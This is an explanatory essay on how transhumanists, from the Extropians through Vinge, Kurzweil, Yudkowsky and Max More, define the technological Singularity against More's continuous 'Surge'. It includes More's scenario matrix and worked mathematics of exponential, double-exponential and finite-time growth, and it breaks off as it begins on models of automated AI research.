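# Singularity or Surge: how transhumanists distinguish two futures and plan for them

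## What do transhumanists mean by the technological Singularity?

Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and restricted intelligence. Many transhumanists hope that they or their descendants will become posthumans, beings whose abilities far exceed those of present humans. They expect technology to change the human condition radically, but they disagree about how the change will unfold. Some foresee a Singularity, a sudden break in history caused by the creation of superhuman intelligence. Others foresee fast and accelerating but continuous change, which the philosopher Max More named a "Surge" in 1998. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes transhumanists as all expecting accelerating technology to bring drastic changes, which could converge on the Singularity. Not all transhumanists, however,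 expect these changes to converge in that way.

### The Extropians

Much of the early argument took place among the Extropians, a group of transhumanists centred in California. Their leading figure was More, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. In 1988 he and his friend Tom Morrow published fifty copies of the first issue of a magazine, *Extropy*. Two years later, according to *The Subculture*, they founded the Extropy Institute with the futurist FM-2030. According to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), the group started its email list in 1991 and held its first conference in 1994, and the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

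"Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, a metaphor for the values of people who want to overcome human limits through technology. The magazine covered life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and uploading (transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer). In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More told the inventor Ray Kurzweil that evolutionary theory had made it clearer to him that humanity need not be the pinnacle of evolution. The group's published principles opposed authoritarian control and favoured decentralised power, and Goertzel, writing as a critic, judged that the vast majority of members were radical libertarians.

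These people thought technology would end ageing, so they had a personal interest in whether it did so in thirty years or in three hundred. More was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonic suspension, the freezing of a body after death in the hope that later medicine can revive it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lists several predictions that a young adult of the 1990s could hope to live to see: the statistician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young Extropian who wrote about AI, predicted in 1996 a Singularity by 2021. "I want to be there when SI is born, nothing less", wrote one contributor to the list thread *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* in September 1998, using "SI" for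 superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. Yudkowsky (1998), in the same thread, argued that some generation would eventually have to choose between Singularity and extinction, and saw no reason to delay the choice.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" is older than the idea transhumanists now attach to it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, with no mention of superhuman minds. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form.

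In a 1965 article, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

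Vinge joined the word to the idea, first in an opinion article of 1983 and then in the essay that made it famous. Vinge (1993), speaking at a NASA symposium, named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent beings;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the human user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

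Vinge grouped the network and interface routes under the name "intelligence amplification" and thought they were probably easier than building an AI from nothing. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity," a human-like mind running much faster, from "strong superhumanity," a better kind of mind that speed alone does not produce. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight.

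Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge used the term differently: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without superhumanity, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

The mathematical name has misled many readers. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, traces it to the point where a function breaks down, usually because it has shot off toward infinity. Vinge had something weaker in mind. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge explained that he had borrowed the term by way of general relativity, for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over. He denied that anything need become infinite, and agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the label's greatest weakness. In the same replies he reduced his position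 to two points:

1. If technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality.
2. Progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Neither point specifies how fast things change once superhuman intelligence exists. Vinge had strong opinions on that, but he left them out of the core.

Other writers shifted the emphasis from the event to the accelerating progress that leads up to it. The Australian author Damien Broderick, in a 1997 book, preferred the name "the Spike", after the shape of that progress on a graph. According to the encyclopedia entry *Technological singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in a 1998 book that the exponential growth of computing power began in machines that preceded the integrated circuit. Kurzweil generalised this into a "law of accelerating returns",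 an exponential trend in technological progress as a whole, and his *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to a mass readership. Because the trend looked regular, he could predict a year for the Singularity, which the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, gives as 2045.

### One word for several claims

By 1998 the word was carrying more than one load, and Bostrom, then a young philosopher, separated three claims in a commentary on Vinge. *Verticality* is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the claim that people will create superhuman artificial intelligence. *Unpredictability* is the claim that beyond a certain point we can know next to nothing about what will happen. Vinge appeared to believe all three, but it was unclear which of them belonged to the definition. Suppose the first two come true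 and the third fails. Has there been no Singularity, or has there been one whose nature Vinge got wrong? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, though worth settling so that people would not talk past one another. (He himself doubted Unpredictability.)

In his reply, Vinge described Verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. Superintelligence is therefore central to his concept, which also includes a mild form of Unpredictability, and Verticality is a further forecast. Someone who expects a Surge has to reject Verticality but can accept both Superintelligence and the mild form of Unpredictability. More, for example, accepted Superintelligence and looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself.

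Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing distinct ideas into "Singularity paste" and sorted those ideas into three schools. Each school makes a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil, John Smart) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so we can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. |
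| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds smarter than any human can use their intelligence to make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

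Yudkowsky observed that the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer hardware past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the other two schools. The event horizon school holds that the future after that point can't be predicted, and the intelligence explosion school holds that progress would be much faster than the old trend.

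A believer in a Surge can accept all three core claims if "shortly" is read loosely. The only strong claim they must deny is the intelligence explosion, since it amounts to Verticality with a mechanism added. They don't need to accept absolute unpredictability either. Kurzweil's smooth curves fit a Surge in that they describe continuous change, but a Surge may slow down and speed up again, which would make his precise dates unreliable.

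A Surge even fits one definition of "Singularity." An old Extropian FAQ defined the word as the inflection point, when technological development is at its fastest and about to slow. Yudkowsky dismissed this as a definition without an argument, which seems fair. In the 1990s, Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist scholar, also listed the inflection point among his senses of the word, along with a "transcension" into something more than human and a "wall" past which prediction fails. Sandberg (2009) later reviewed many more definitions and models, from conceptual sketches to detailed models of economic growth.

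Philosophers have since narrowed the usage somewhat. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, in which change gets ever faster with unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, and a moderate sense, Good's intelligence explosion, which he adopts. Thorstad (2024), examining what he calls the singularity hypothesis, describes a singularity as a "fundamental discontinuity in human history". After such a break, what happens to people would turn mainly on their relations with artificial agents. More meant his word "Surge" to exclude this discontinuity.

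### Hard and soft takeoff

A takeoff is the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months and a soft one years to decades, though these boundaries have never been firm. Vinge (2005) suggested that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors, and that a soft one would take years, with even its beginning and end open to debate. Bostrom has used "the singularity hypothesis" only for the abrupt case, in which an easily modifiable "seed AI" improves itself in ever shorter cycles and reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. He contrasts this with a more gradual transition with several centres.

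Vinge used "Singularity" more broadly, to include a soft takeoff, in which the change is spread over years. He put the books of Kurzweil and Moravec, two of the best-known forecasters of the Singularity, in that category. Vinge hoped they were right. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought was quite possibly beyond any rational planning.

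### The discussion of 1998

More's remark about a Surge came from an organised debate. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to test anything, so he asked people to focus on the views of Vinge, the person most associated with the word. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) records that he invited 34 people to comment. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler were invited but did not take part. Thirteen people did, including More, Bostrom, Broderick, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Hanson and the science fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin. Vinge answered each of them, and the debate then continued from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians' email list, where anyone could join. A version with the same title (Brin, Broderick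 and colleagues, 2013), published in *The Transhumanist Reader*, lists eight of the contributors as authors.

The criticism surprised Vinge, because people had earlier mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. These commentators largely did not dispute this and instead attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge conceded some of the argument, and Hanson said in a post to the list that he was mostly satisfied. Hanson wrote that the central issue was now timing, since most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become very hard for us to imagine over a billion years, whereas Vinge thought this likely within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

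Vinge's answer, which Hanson forwarded to the Extropians email list (1998) on 16 September, set out three scenarios for planning: no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. When pressed to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff first, arising from fine-grained distributed systems (networks of many small processors). The second was a future in which no Singularity happens because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines are growing together into one large organism. He thought Metaman would probably bring a very gentle takeoff.

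Hanson conceded the same day, writing "O.K. Uncle". He took Vinge to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen were not part of the concept. If Hanson was right, More could have accepted Vinge's definition and still expected a Surge.

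## What is the Surge, and does it replace the Singularity or describe one form of it?

In 1998 More contrasted the Surge with the Singularity. In 2002 he called it a kind of Singularity, in 2009 he separated the two again, and in 2012 he described the Surge as part of what people usually call the Singularity. Throughout, he expected progress to accelerate without a sudden break, but the shape of the curve he had in mind also changed, less visibly than the label.

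### The first versions

More's comment in Hanson's 1998 discussion does not define the Surge. He spent nearly all of it on two assumptions he found in the Singularity idea: that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically, and that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks. He introduced the word only in the last paragraph, where he wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." Readers had to infer its meaning from what he denied. The word was not yet limited to people who doubted the Singularity, since Broderick used "runaway surge" in the same set of comments to mean the steep part of his Spike.

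More thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, which would still be rapid by historical standards. But his argument did not depend on that estimate. He wrote that "even if superintelligence appears discontinuously, the effects on the world will be continuous", because a superintelligence would have to work through slower people, firms and machines. In this original sense, "Surge" describes how the effects unfold, so a Surge could begin with a sudden invention.

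Four years later Kurzweil asked him to define the Singularity. In the dialogue between More and Kurzweil, More offered three definitions, since the word meant different things to different people:

1. A "prediction horizon", a time beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. Some writers fix it at a date, sometimes around 2035. More thought the horizon could also move: as progress accelerates, people see fewer years ahead, but the horizon itself shifts to later dates.
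2. An "AI-Singularity", which he associated with Moravec. Superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI and leaves humans behind in a runaway acceleration. In happier versions the AIs raise humans to their own level by uploading them.
3. A "surge into a transhuman and posthuman era". Technology transforms the human condition rapidly but without a discontinuity, and the rate of change need not come anywhere near infinity.

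More let the surge share the name "Singularity" for two reasons. The passage from human to posthuman would be historically brief, a "phase transition", even if not mathematically instantaneous, and posthuman life would differ so much from ours that people today would probably find it largely incomprehensible. In Bostrom's terms, More kept Superintelligence and much of Unpredictability but dropped Verticality.

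The 2002 version is also broader. In 1998 More had asked what superintelligence would do to the world. By 2002 the Surge included an end to ageing and control over one's own emotions, and superintelligence was a central driver but only one part of the change. He thought that people could be at different stages of the transition at the same time, and that very long lives were fairly likely to come before superintelligence. Asked for a date, he said no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess of around the middle of the century. He still granted that a single runaway AI was entirely possible.

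Kurzweil accepted the word, replying that his own laws of technological evolution implied "at least a 'surge' form of Singularity" in the first half of the century. He took the rival picture of a wall to require infinite change at some moment. In a surge, the growth rate never becomes infinite, though it may look that way to someone who cannot keep up, and he expected humans to keep up better by enhancing themselves. Although he and More, who doubted the Singularity, apparently agreed on the description, they had different curves in mind. Kurzweil expected a double exponential, in which the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, while More expected progress to accelerate "perhaps not quite as fast as some projections suggest".

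The agreement did not last. Around 2006, soon after More had spoken at a Singularity Summit at Stanford, the journalist Freyermuth interviewed him in *The Future Hasn't Started Yet*, and More called himself "a little bit of a Singularity skeptic". He accepted that technological change was accelerating, that it would radically alter human lives and that superintelligence would come, but he did not see "a single point of maximum acceleration". He pointed out that life had already changed in ways that nobody a few hundred years ago could have imagined, yet we still recognise a lot of it.

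### Scenario learning and the matrix of 2009

More discusses the Surge most fully in a 2009 blog post, *Singularity and Surge Scenarios*, where it becomes one of several levels of change. He complained less about Kurzweil's forecast of the Singularity than about how people discussed it. Kurzweil's version had been so successful that people discussed only whether they were for or against it, and More compared its pull on all talk of the future to that of a black hole. He wanted people to consider a wider range of futures.

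His method is a form of what businesses and governments call scenario planning, in which planners describe several different futures and look for strategies that would work in more than one of them. More preferred the name "scenario learning", because the exercise prepares people's minds and helps them use what they have learned in their decisions. Scenarios help people see which large forces push the future in different directions, and a scenario can be useful even if it never comes true. He insisted that this is not forecasting, which tries to say what will happen or how probable it is. The scenarios have to be diverse enough, though, and More thought those in the Singularity debate were not.

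Mitchell Porter, an Australian transhumanist, had proposed something similar in the 1998 discussion. He suggested gathering all the Singularity scenarios, including those in which no Singularity happens, and looking for the assumptions that separate one from another. Each assumption answers some question, which might be cosmological, ontological or historical. Porter would draw a "scenario matrix" with one axis for each question, so that every cell holds one possible set of answers. Known scenarios would then sit in a common frame, and each empty cell would stand for a type of scenario that nobody had developed yet. He also wanted "transhumanist world models", which would add uploading, nanotechnology and intelligence increase to the usual demographics, economy and environment. One could even model the growth of intelligence, he thought, by assuming some relation between the difficulty of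 the next improvement and the resources of whoever attempts it. (He added the usual warning about garbage in, garbage out.)

Porter left the number of axes open, and More used two. The first is the degree of change, which has five levels. The second is how the change comes about. In "voluntarist" scenarios it emerges from many separate decisions, while in "authoritarian" ones a central power directs it.

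| Level of change | Voluntarist | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regression or Reversal: people lose or give up technology they had | U-Turn (with a variant called Mojo Lost) | Hard Return |
| 2. Stationary: people keep existing technology and develop nothing new | Steady State (variant: Stagnant Sustainability) | Full Stop (variant: Hard Green, or Green Totalitarianism) |
| 3. Linear Progressive: slow, gradual advance | Strolling | Marching |
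| 4. Constrained Exponentially Progressive: the Surge | Emergent Surge | Forced Surge |
| 5. Super-exponentially Progressive: the Singularity | Humanity-Positive Singularity | A Singularity that goes badly for humanity |

In U-Turn, a civilisation gives up some or all of its technology, along with the social structures that depend on it. More found this hard to imagine on a global scale, except perhaps through cultural exhaustion with the complexity of modern life, the variant called Mojo Lost. A global war or a world theocracy could produce Hard Return. He placed the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish genetic, nanotechnological and robotic technologies at the Stationary level, as a partial case. He thought Steady State quite implausible, except in a far future when science had nothing left to discover. He found Full Stop more plausible and offered western Europe from about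 500 to 1000 as a near example. The comparison is weak, because heavy ploughs and water mills spread through Europe in those centuries.

Linear Progressive, which More also called "Boring Future", is the world of most television science fiction, where the recent past is a good guide to the near future. He believed that most people expect something like it. He saw little need to divide it into voluntarist and authoritarian versions, so he only named them.

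The Surge differs from this in that the past century is no longer a good guide to the next. Progress in many technologies and cultures is exponential, though not necessarily all of the time. Technology surges ahead, sometimes slows down, and surges again, but change accelerates overall. Max More expected change between 2010 and 2060 to be much greater than between 1960 and 2010. This was a forecast, despite what he had said about the method, and so were his 2002 dates. He used "Surge" both for a future he thought worth planning for and for the future he expected, and he did not always separate the two.

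Some early readers described futures that fell between the categories. Stefano Vaj feared a long Full Stop "with a hint of Strolling", in which a society uses slightly better technology than ours to prevent any further breakthroughs. Giulio Prisco, another transhumanist writer, said that as an engineer he knew the world was messier than an equation. He looked forward to a Surge with roadblocks, false starts and backward steps, rising at a rate "halfway between linear and exponential".

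Hervé Musseau found a real fault in the last row. The columns are supposed to separate emergent change from centrally directed change, but More's names for Level 5 separate good outcomes from bad ones. Musseau objected that a voluntarist Singularity could go badly, for instance by producing an unfriendly AI, and that an authoritarian one could go well, since a dictatorial laboratory might enforce the creation of a friendly AI. More's own example shows the difficulty. He called Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI", an AI designed to be good for humanity, a clear instance of the Humanity-Positive Singularity. But if one small team built such an AI and it went on to determine everyone's future, the change would be about as centralised as possible.

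The trouble seems to start in More's account of the columns, where he sorted scenarios both by how the change comes about and by "the form it ends up taking". The first need not determine the second, since a free market might produce a technology that concentrates power. Porter's procedure would have kept origin and outcome on separate axes, giving twenty cells instead of ten. The larger table would have a separate place for an Emergent Surge that goes badly, which the ten-cell version lacks.

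### A series of surges

More's next description of the Surge is looser. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity*, published on a technology blog on 27 April 2012, quotes him as finding the Singularity "a little bit too 'singular'". He thought the idea seemed to assume that many different technologies converge and take off at the same pace. He considered it more likely that a Surge would occur and might trail off or slow down, or that there would be "maybe a series of surges".

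The blog presents these sentences as More's writing, but they read like speech. They probably come from a video interview by Adam Ford. *H+ Magazine* published an edited transcript of it on 12 January 2012 as *The Singularity and Transhumanism*. The source is uncertain because 33rd Square credits a different one, "Exponential Times". If the sentences do come from the interview, More gave this most quoted definition of the Surge aloud, and it would be unwise to read too much into single words.

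Still, it differs from the earlier Surge, which was a movement of civilisation as a whole, or of the human condition. Here a surge is a rapid rise in the growth of a single technology, and there can be a series of them, as one would expect if different technologies took off at different times. Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the 1998 discussion, had expected much the same. He no longer believed in a single point after which development would speed up without limit, and foresaw periods of ever faster growth in many areas. He also noted that people tend to watch whichever quantity is about to peak. They had watched population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and by 1998 they were watching computer memory and speed.

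More's other new point was that a surge "doesn't last forever" but gradually tails off or flattens. He called it part of what people usually mean by the Singularity, presumably the steep stretch of the curve without the vertical line at the end. He now had a stricter test for the Singularity itself than before, requiring an infinite rate of change within a finite time.

He seems to have kept the idea that the curve flattens. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports him as saying that regulation and culture often make technology adoption follow a slow S-curve instead of a smooth exponential. An S-curve starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels out. By then Prisco, who used to find the Extropians' timelines unrealistic, had become far more optimistic because of AI, while his friend More had grown more cautious about the short term.

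In 2025 More returned to the subject in a series of essays, including *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* (22 June) and *The Non-Singular Singularity* (24 August). In the August essay he separates the senses of "Singularity", which he abbreviates as AC, IE and PH. The first two evidently stand for accelerating change and intelligence explosion, which are also two of Yudkowsky's schools, and PH fits the prediction horizon of the 2002 dialogue. More asks whether to expect an intelligence explosion once human-level or superhuman AI exists, and whether people could keep the accelerating change while preventing the other two.

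Accelerating change with no intelligence explosion and no prediction horizon is very close to what More had been calling a Surge. But in the question, this future is something people might be able to bring about, whereas in 1998 More expected the Surge to happen whatever people wished, because the world is slow to respond. If avoiding an intelligence explosion takes deliberate effort, that slowness may not be enough. The future in the question also has stricter conditions than the Surge he described in 2002, when he expected posthuman life to be largely incomprehensible to present humans and thought a moving prediction horizon was compatible with a Surge.

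### Where the definitions conflict

The differences between these versions matter because they can lead to different classifications of the same future. Suppose a laboratory builds a superintelligence next year, without warning, and its effects then spread through the economy over forty years. By More's 1998 standard this is a Surge, and he deliberately allowed for such a case. By the 2009 standard it seems to be a Singularity, because Level 5 includes any scenario with "the discontinuous arrival of superintelligence".

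Level 5 also includes anyone who expects double-exponential progress. A double exponential grows faster and faster, but it is continuous and has a finite value on every date, so the level combines a sudden event with a smooth curve. Its heading, "super-exponential", does not separate the two, because only some super-exponential curves become infinite at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, draws attention to a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in this way.

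Kurzweil's forecast falls into different categories under different definitions. In 2002, Kurzweil could call it a surge without More having to redefine anything. In 2009, the same forecast belonged in the Singularity row because of its double exponential. Under the 2012 wording, it is hard to place. It never reaches an infinite rate of change, so it is not a Singularity, and it does not tail off over the decades that interested Kurzweil, so it is not a Surge either. Vinge, who made the Singularity famous, denied that anything need become infinite, so by the 2012 wording he was not predicting a Singularity.

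The Surge has a similar problem, because "exponential, with setbacks" and "tails off" can describe very different futures. If a measure of technological capability doubles every ten years for a century, it ends up 1,024 times as large. If it doubles for forty years and then flattens for good, it ends up 16 times as large. If it doubles for forty years, stands still for twenty and doubles for another forty, it ends up 256 times as large, the same as if it had doubled every twelve and a half years throughout. All three follow the same path for the first forty years, so nobody could tell them apart during that time from the numbers alone.

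The interrupted case fits both what More wrote in 2009 and his "series of surges". The case that flattens for good fits only the singular "Surge which might trail off". It would fit Level 4 poorly, since change accelerates overall at that level, and after the flattening it would look like Level 2. Both of More's versions can hold as long as new surges keep arriving and are large enough. The word "series" has to imply that condition, and he did not say what would guarantee it.

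The boundary between the Surge and ordinary progress is also unclear. A reader of the August 2025 essay objected that technological change might not be accelerating, and cited American productivity, which grew by 110 percent from 1950 to 1985 but by only 79 percent from 1985 to 2020. If productivity in 1950 is set at 100, it reached 210 in 1985 and about 376 in 2020. Linear growth would have added another 110 points in the later period, and exponential growth would have added 231. The actual gain was about 166, a little less than halfway between them, which is close to the rate that Prisco had named in 2009. Productivity is only a rough measure of technology, but the example shows that "accelerating" is ambiguous, because the later gain was larger in points but smaller in percent. More's comparison of 2010–2060 with 1960–2010 does not make clear which measure he meant.

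The reply to this reader, apparently More's own, conceded that there was no trend toward faster economic growth and that AI had so far given no sign of one. It added that many enthusiasts do not count on a smooth exponential, because they think the singularity will be a "phase change" that breaks the trend. More had used "phase change" in 2002 as a name for his own Surge, but by 2025 the term described the singularity these enthusiasts expected.

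### A working definition

Most of these conflicts disappear if the definition is based on how fast the human condition changes, and leaves open how superintelligence arrives and which equation the curve follows. More took this position in 1998 and has contradicted it less often than any other part of his view. From here on, "Surge" means rapid, accelerating but continuous change that transforms the human condition over decades and may slow down and speed up again. "Singularity" means a sudden break in which superhuman intelligence transforms the human condition within months or less.

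A Surge can include a sudden breakthrough in AI if the effects take decades to unfold. It can also include pauses, but a single burst of progress that levels off permanently does not count unless it was enough to make people posthuman. Ordinary growth of the kind seen since 1950 does not qualify, however one measures its acceleration. Double-exponential growth can begin as a Surge and, if nothing slows it, become so fast that people living through it could not tell it from a sudden break. Either a Surge or a Singularity could be emergent or directed, and good or bad for people.

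Under this definition, the Surge is an alternative to the Singularity if "Singularity" means a sudden break, but it is one form of the Singularity in Vinge's broader sense, which includes soft takeoffs. The definition doesn't cover transformations that take longer than months but less than decades. One that took three years would be slow compared with the "hours or days" that More disputed in 1998, but far too fast for the institutions whose slowness he was counting on.

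## How do the two kinds of growth differ mathematically?

A quantity that doubles every two years grows about 1,000-fold in twenty years and about a million-fold in forty, but it is always finite. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, starting at two years, the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total. Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years, so the quantity becomes infinite when they end. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used this example in 1985, as Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If machines did the research that makes computers faster, each doubling of their speed would halve the time they needed for the next one.

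A quantity can become infinite in a finite time even if its doubling times don't halve. If the first doubling takes 2 years and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 20 years. But the doubling times have to shrink fast enough. If the nth doubling takes 2/n years (2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on), the doublings become arbitrarily short, but their total time grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. The first hundred doublings take about ten years. This growth is roughly a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially.

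### The equations of Kurzweil and Moravec

In the 2002 dialogue between More and Kurzweil, Kurzweil used two main variables: V, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to V. Leaving out the constants, V = W and dW/dt = V, so dW/dt = W, where dW/dt is the rate at which W rises. Knowledge therefore grows at a constant percentage rate, which is ordinary exponential growth.

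Kurzweil then added spending on computers, N, which he took to grow exponentially by itself: N = e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. Knowledge now grows at the rate dW/dt = a·e^(gt)·W, with a constant a. Dividing by W gives the percentage growth rate, a·e^(gt), and adding up these rates from time 0 gives

W(t) = W(0) · exp[(a/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

where exp[x] is another way of writing e^x. This is a true double exponential. The formula printed in the dialogue is not one, although Kurzweil called it that. It has the form V = A·(B^(ct))^(dt). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to A·B^(cd·t²), in which the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage.

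The slip did not affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because the curve he fitted to twentieth-century computers is a real double exponential. It gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). On this curve, the doubling time falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and 8 months in 2050. Kurzweil used the curve to forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049.

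In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) considered V = W, where V is computing power and W is knowledge, too pessimistic because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed, a better chip design doubles the output of each circuit and a better process fits in twice as many circuits, the combined gain is a factor of eight. He therefore assumed V = e^W. Growth then depends on who does the research. While a fixed number of unassisted humans add to knowledge at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1 and V = e^t, which is Moore's law. Once computers do all the research, dW/dt = e^W and V = 1/(t* − t), which becomes infinite at the date t*.

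Moravec and Kurzweil agreed that V = e^W was too optimistic and V = W too pessimistic, and they looked for the weakest assumption that still made W infinite in a finite time. Moravec found that functions that grow much more slowly than e^W, such as V = e^√W, were enough. Kurzweil tried V = W², reasoning that the power of each computer and the resources spent on computers might both grow in proportion to knowledge. With dW/dt = V + 1, where the 1 can stand for steady human research, the solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2.

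In Kurzweil's analysis, if spending grows exponentially over time regardless of what computers achieve, the result is a double exponential, which stays finite. If spending grows in proportion to knowledge, more knowledge brings more spending, which brings more knowledge, and the result becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil concluded that the choice between the Singularity as "wall" and as "surge" comes from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

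Moravec (2003) shows in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* how small the difference can be. He took dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting at x = 1, and found x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. Any exponent above 1 makes x infinite in finite time. An exponent of 2 does so at t = 1, 1.1 at t = 10 and 1.01 at t = 100. At t = 1, the curve with exponent 1.1 has reached 2.87, while the plain exponential, with exponent 1, has reached 2.72.

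### A general test

The cases above, except the one where spending depends on the date, have the form dW/dt = f(W). W then takes time dW/f(W) to grow by a small amount dW, so the time it needs to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(W) from its starting value to infinity. If f stays positive, W becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when this integral converges.

The borderline lies just above exponential growth. If f(W) = W ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm, substituting u = ln W turns the integral of 1/f(W) into the integral of 1/u, which grows without limit, so W stays finite at every finite time. If f(W) = W (ln W)², the same substitution gives the integral of 1/u², which converges, so W becomes infinite in finite time.

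| dW/dt | Starting value | Solution | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | e^t | No |
| W ln W | e | exp[e^t], a double exponential | No |
| W (ln W)² | e | exp[1/(1 − t)] | Yes, at t = 1 |
| W^1.1 | 1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | Yes, at t = 10 |
| W² | 1 | 1/(1 − t) | Yes, at t = 1 |
| e^W | 0 | −ln(1 − t) | Yes, at t = 1 |

The two logarithmic curves both start at 2.72. At t = 0.1, the first is at 3.02 and the second is at 3.04. At t = 0.5, they are at 5.2 and 7.4, and at t = 0.9, they are at 12 and 22,000.

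Ord notes that Kurzweil came to prefer the W ln W form in 2003, because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord suggests this form could arise if adding researchers also made each one slightly more productive, with the gain growing as the logarithm of their number. He concedes that the zone is narrow when time is continuous, and that almost any tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push growth out of it.

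### Benford's resistive term

Gregory Benford, who is a physicist as well as a novelist, remarked in the 1998 discussion that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that there is always such a term, because nothing works perfectly. He gave no equation, but this one does what he described:

dW/dt = kW² / (1 + W/K).

While W is far below K, the denominator is close to 1 and growth follows kW², which is heading for infinity. Once W is far above K, the denominator is close to W/K and the equation becomes dW/dt = kK·W, an exponential with growth rate kK. The exact solution gives the time needed to climb from W₀ to W:

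t = (1/k)(1/W₀ − 1/W) + (1/kK) ln(W/W₀).

The first part never exceeds 1/(kW₀), the time at which W would have become infinite without resistance. The second part is the time exponential growth would take, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose that W starts at 1 and k is 0.02 per year. Without resistance, W initially grows at 2 percent a year and becomes infinite after 50 years. With resistance, W eventually doubles every three and a half years if K = 10, and every 13 days if K = 1,000. After ten years, W is 1.25 both without resistance and with K = 1,000, and 1.22 with K = 10.

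Benford was right that resistance keeps W finite, but that alone does not turn a Singularity into a Surge. If the human condition changed in step with W, K = 10 would give a Surge, while K = 1,000 would give a sudden break.

The resistance also has to grow with W. If it only divided the growth rate by a constant, W would still become infinite in finite time, but later.

### Models of automated research

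Recent models apply the same mathematics to AI systems that do AI research. Many start from an equation of the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

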